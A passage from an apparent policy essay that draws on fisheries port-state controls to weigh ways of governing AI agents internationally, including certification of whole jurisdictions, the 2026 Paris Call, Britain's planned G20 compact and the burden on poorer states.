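Some governments stay out of the fisheries treaty because they fear that inspections will drive vessels away. The Pew Charitable Trusts (2024) commissioned a study of six ports in five countries to test this. In four of them, stricter controls had no discernible effect on foreign vessels' movements. Visits to Thailand stayed fairly stable between 2014 and 2019, even though it began tightening its controls in 2016. Visits to the Marshall Islands fell by 11 per cent between 2017 and 2018, after controls there became stricter, but local experts blamed changes in fishing patterns and in the services vessels needed.

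Six ports are a small sample, and the study could not easily separate the effects of particular controls because each port applied them differently. Its explanation is still convincing. Vessels come to Thailand for its tuna processing plants, and they use ports near good fishing grounds, so a more lenient port without those advantages is a poor substitute.

A country that hosts ordinary data centres has less protection, since a deployer can move an agent to another country's machines in minutes. A country with many customers is more like Thailand, because a deployer that wants to sell phones to French people cannot find those buyers in a more lenient country. France could therefore probably set conditions for payments and accounts with little loss of business.

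Enforcement can have an effect even while some states remain lenient. Illegal fishing in the Southern Ocean fell substantially between 1995 and 2009, according to *Adapting to Regional Enforcement*, a study of efforts to stop it there. Enforcement made business harder for the operators but did not force all of them to stop. They adapted by moving out of the waters that Britain, France and Australia patrolled, fishing for a different species of toothfish and changing the flags they used.

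### Certifying countries instead of agents

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes putting the pressure on governments, through an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions. The proposal borrows from the international regimes for shipping, aviation and money laundering. It excludes AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes.

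1. A group of states agrees on minimum standards for AI and sets up the organisation.
2. The organisation checks whether each country has put the standards into law and is able to enforce them.
3. Participating states forbid imports of products that contain AI from uncertified countries anywhere in their supply chains.
4. They also refuse to export specialised chips and other AI inputs to those countries.

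*International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack 2024) describes two versions of its proposal. In the basic version, each country chooses whether to adopt the trade restrictions, while the strong version requires a country to write them into law before it can get a certificate. Governments normally need political will to punish a country that breaks an agreement, and each would rather let others do it. Under the strong version, punishment is automatic, so a government would need political will to prevent it.

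Trager and colleagues admit that the strong version would be harder to launch. It could also collapse if an important market left, because other countries might then drop their own restrictions. They suggest starting with a small group, which would also put pressure on wider negotiations by offering an alternative to them.

The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, checks whether foreign governments meet international safety standards. If a government does not, the agency can ban all of that country's airlines from operating in the United States.

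Certifying countries would solve part of the identity problem, because a country like Panama can't take on a new identity the way a deployer can get a new name for $500. If a haven lost its certificate, every deployer there would be at a disadvantage, including those that paid it the most in taxes and fees. Deployers could move to a certified country, where they would face a better regulator.

Software often shows little sign of where it came from, unlike a ship's cargo, which has papers, or an aircraft, which has an airline's name on it. If a deployer in an uncertified country rented a server in Germany and used an American model, a French shop would see a German internet address. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods and expect export controls to develop further. In the meantime, companies at the access points would have to identify the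 deployer.

The proposal also concentrates on the most capable models. One option is to require a licence to develop or deploy any model that took more than about 10²⁴ calculations to train, with that threshold adjusted later. A deployer in a haven could cause harm with an agent built on somebody else's model without ever training one. The approach could extend to such deployers, but each country's regulator would then have far more inspecting to do.

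Certifying countries can also be unfair to individual companies. A careful deployer in an uncertified country would lose its foreign customers because of its government's failures. Port inspectors, by contrast, can let a sound ship sail even if its flag state has a terrible record.

### The common rules available in late 2026

Certification and inspection need standards that several countries accept. The broadest recent text is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) first listed six governments and ten companies as signatories. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) later listed nine governments and nine companies, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omitting Sakana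 AI.

Parts of the Paris Call would be useful to inspectors. The signatories promise to work towards a common framework for evaluating advanced models, publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format and build a public repository for them. They also want to classify incidents consistently and share warnings about serious ones. Port inspectors have long had a similar system, THETIS.

Developers that signed Macron's Paris Call promise to follow safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise, so the standards can still differ from country to country. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, points out that the Call sets no shared limits on risk, and reports the French safety group CeSIA's complaint that it lacks enforcement power. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took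 part in the discussions.

Britain wants an agreement among a larger group. It will hold the presidency of the G20, which includes the United States, China and the EU, in 2027, and hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" there. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
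- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

These are still aims, and an inspector could not suspend an agent for failing to be "a force for good". The government says its AI Security Institute will publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek international agreement before it introduces its own AI law. That could help avoid conflicting rules, but if the talks take years, British authorities may have few AI rules of their own to enforce.

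The United States and China have also talked directly. After meeting President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Donald Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed. He gave no details, so inspectors have no rules from these talks to apply yet. An agreement between the two countries would matter more for coverage than almost any other, because they have so many of the models, chips and customers.

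The Paris Call has the most detailed text of the three, the Manchester Compact would have the widest membership, and the US–China talks involve the two countries whose absence would hurt most. None yet has a requirement for AI agents as specific as the rule that a lifeboat must work. They also mostly concern developers of advanced models, not deployers of agents. The EU's AI Act is binding and more detailed, but it is one region's law and is poorly suited to agents.

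### Protectionism

A government could use safety rules to keep out foreign competitors. For example, it could require every shopping agent to pass a test that only one domestic laboratory offers, and put foreign deployers last in the queue. It could also set a bond so high that only the largest domestic companies can afford it.

Applying the same tests and bonds to domestic agents defends well against the first kind of abuse and closes the gap that fishing vessels use. It helps less when the bond is high, because equal treatment still favours whoever has more money. A bond proportional to the agent's spending would be fairer. Governments could also accept test results from qualified laboratories in other countries and let deployers appeal exclusions.

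Jurisdictional certification has a political version of the same problem. The countries that control the certifying organisation could refuse a rival's certificate for reasons unrelated to safety, or use inspections to learn about its technology. Trager and colleagues want the organisation's board to include countries with and without advanced AI industries, along with technical experts and civil society. They also want national regulators, rather than foreign inspectors, to deal with companies, which would make it harder to steal secrets.

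Powerful countries may refuse to join unless they get extra votes or permanent seats. The International Atomic Energy Agency reserves board seats for the ten countries with the most advanced nuclear technology. A similar rule for AI might bring in the United States and China, but smaller countries would have good reason to worry about how those two used their influence.

### The burden on poorer states

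Poorer countries would find it hard to pay for inspectors who can test AI agents, since even the EU's AI Office has trouble hiring enough staff. If these countries stayed out of the inspection system, deployers might use them as havens. Under a certification scheme, local companies could also lose access to foreign customers and chips.

Experience with fishing suggests that poverty need not keep countries out of a port-control treaty. FAO's *Equatorial Guinea becomes Party to the PSMA* (2025) counts 31 African states covered by the treaty. The Marshall Islands tightened its port controls before it joined. The Pew Charitable Trusts find that a country's quality of government and income together explain only 10 per cent of the differences in risk between port states.

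Joining is easier than doing the required work, though. The fisheries treaty's system for exchanging inspection reports has been available since 2023, but members have not yet made full use of it, and many records in FAO's global register of vessels are incomplete. An AI register with many members and few usable records would have the same problem, because a payment company could not recognise a suspended deployer if the country that suspended it had never entered the deployer's name.

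Trager and colleagues suggest that the international organisation monitor companies on behalf of countries that request it. One team of testers could then serve 20 small states, none of which could afford its own. Britain's offer to share its AI Security Institute's expertise with other governments could be a start.

If poorer countries had to pay the full cost of testers, many would probably stay out, and richer members would lose part of the coverage they need. Rich countries with many customers for AI agents would therefore have a selfish reason to help pay, since an agent that a poor country fails to stop may be spending their citizens' money.
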